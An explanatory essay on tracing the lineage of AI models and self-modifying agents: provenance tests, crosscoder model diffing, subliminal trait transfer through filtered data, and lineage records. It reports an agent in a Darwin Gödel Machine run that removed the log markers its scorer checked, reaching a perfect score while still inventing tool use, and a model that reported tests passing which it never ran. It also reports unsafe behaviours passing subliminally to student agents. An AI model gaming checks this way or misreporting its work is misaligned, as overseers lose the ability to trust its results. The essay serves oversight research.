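If an AI system trained a successor from scratch, the successor would inherit none of its weights. The two might still resemble each other if the same procedure produced both. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) summarises each weight matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, then compares models by how this number changes from layer to layer. In experiments on more than 110 pairs of models, similarity was generally lowest for models with independent origins, higher for different sizes in the same series and highest for models with a shared base. Earlier methods had struggled to separate the first two groups.

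Tests on weights can't detect a parent that contributed only its outputs. *SELF* (2025) gives the example of FuseLLM-7B, which started from the weights of Llama2-7B and learned from the outputs of two other models. In its test, a distance below 24 counts as a match. The distance to Llama2-7B was 0.44, but the distances to the other two models were 56.5 and 44.6, so the test missed both.

Comparing models' outputs might reveal such a parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that treats unusually similar outputs as evidence of descent. Testers can use a stricter threshold to reduce false matches and more samples to reduce missed ones. But the test may still match independently developed models that behave alike, and it may miss a descendant whose behavior has changed greatly over a long series of modifications.

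### Model diffing

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what changed, which can't be learned just from knowing that version 20 descends from version 19. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns a single set of features from the activations of both versions. A feature that helps rebuild only the new version's activations may represent something the new version has learned.

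According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the advantage of model diffing over behavioural tests is that researchers needn't know what to look for. Earlier work had shown its practical value only in comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. The paper extends the method to models with different architectures by reserving some features for each model and others for what they share. Researchers would need a tool of this kind to compare a self-modifying system with a successor it had redesigned.

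Small changes are harder to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. Comparing activations directly may work better in such cases, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the differences can be informative. If a system changes in many small steps, a crosscoder might miss the changes between neighbouring versions but detect the total change from the root.

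A feature that exists only in the new model still needs interpretation. If nobody can say what it represents, model diffing can at least show which version it first appeared in, and the record can show what data that version was trained on.

### Descent through training data

Training data can pass on more than its visible content. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure:

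1. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
4. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers but never sees the teacher's prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one case, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's assigned favourite, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The figure fell to 0.9% when the researchers replaced the system prompt used in training with the model's default one. A developer who tested the student only with the default prompt would have concluded that it had learned nothing about wolves.

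Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile artifact of LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts this, reporting that the effect doesn't require LoRA and that teacher and student don't need the same starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. The results may differ because that work used base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, while Nief and colleagues used chat models.

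Part of the explanation is geometric. In the account that *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives, teacher and student start from the same weights. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher a distance ε in a direction Δ of length 1. Training on the teacher's data then moves the student by δ, and its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

Suppose a model has two weights, the student starts at (0, 0), and the teacher is at (1, 0). If training on numbers moves the student to (0.1, 0.2), the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85. The student is closer to the teacher, although most of its movement was in an unrelated direction. This account doesn't explain transfer between models that start from different weights.

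The effect also occurs in agents. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student models inherited a teacher's unsafe preference for certain actions, even though they trained only on logs of safe behaviour from which the researchers had removed telltale keywords. In one version, the teacher habitually tried chmod, a command that changes file permissions, before any alternative.

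Testing a student for its teacher's known faults may not be enough. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's.

A lineage record should count a model as a parent if it wrote training data for another model, and should include the prompt the parent was given at the time. In the automated repair experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so it is one of the resulting model's parents. If developers later found a fault in such a parent, they could use the record to identify every model trained on its data. They probably couldn't identify those models by reading the data or comparing weights.

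### The hallucination run

A lineage record exposed a false improvement in a Darwin Gödel Machine run, where an agent removed the markers used to detect invented tool use. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none.

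Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point if its log contained no invented tool use. An agent that passed this check could earn up to one more if every call to the model used a tool. The final score was the average across tasks, so the maximum was 2.

The agent's program wrote markers into the log whenever it ran a real tool. A model imitating a tool call would imitate the markers too, so the scoring function looked for them in the text the model wrote.

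Node 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text if no tool had run. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still invented tool use. It had removed the markers, so the model had none to imitate and the scoring function found nothing.

People could see in the archive exactly which lines had changed. The old lines wrote a marker for each tool's name, input and result, and the new ones stored the same information in another format. The code included an accurate comment that it used a structured format instead of text markers, but a programmer who didn't know how the scoring worked could have approved the change as routine tidying.

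Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, says in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the traceable lineage let the team catch the problem quickly. But node 114 had the highest score of any agent, and the archive didn't flag it as suspicious. Someone had to read the change and know what the markers were for. When there are too many versions to read, developers could start with those whose scores jumped after very few changes.

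### Whether a record can replace understanding

A record of successive modifications gives people some control over a system they don't understand. If version 37 starts deleting files, they can go back to version 36 without knowing the cause. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that programs in the 1990s did something similar automatically. At each checkpoint, such a program undid recent self-modifications that had not led to faster long-term reward.

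Undoing a change is typically easier in a scaffold than in weights. Developers can often remove one faulty function from a scaffold and keep later improvements. Restoring an old weights file is just as easy, but it discards everything the model has learned since. Developers also have to restore every part of the system that changed. In Tallam's experiment, the agent's style stayed partly altered after its original description was restored, because its memories remained.

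A lineage record helps only after somebody notices a fault, and it shows what changed but not what the change does. An engineer can often work out what a change to code does, but not what a change to billions of weights does. A note such as "trained on 5,000 corrected answers" describes the procedure, but not whether the model learned to give correct answers or only to sound confident.

A lineage record is only as reliable as whatever writes it. Sakana AI reports that an agent fabricated a log showing that its tests had passed. The log then became part of the agent's input, and it continued as though its changes had passed. A lineage record that relied on that log would have contained the same false result.

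In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't edit the code that maintains the archive, but Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents can edit their own improvement procedure. If that procedure also wrote the lineage record, an agent could leave out a change or describe it wrongly, even by accident. A separate program that the agent can't edit should therefore compare the versions, run the tests and store the results. It can also store the agent's stated reason for each change, marked as the agent's own account.
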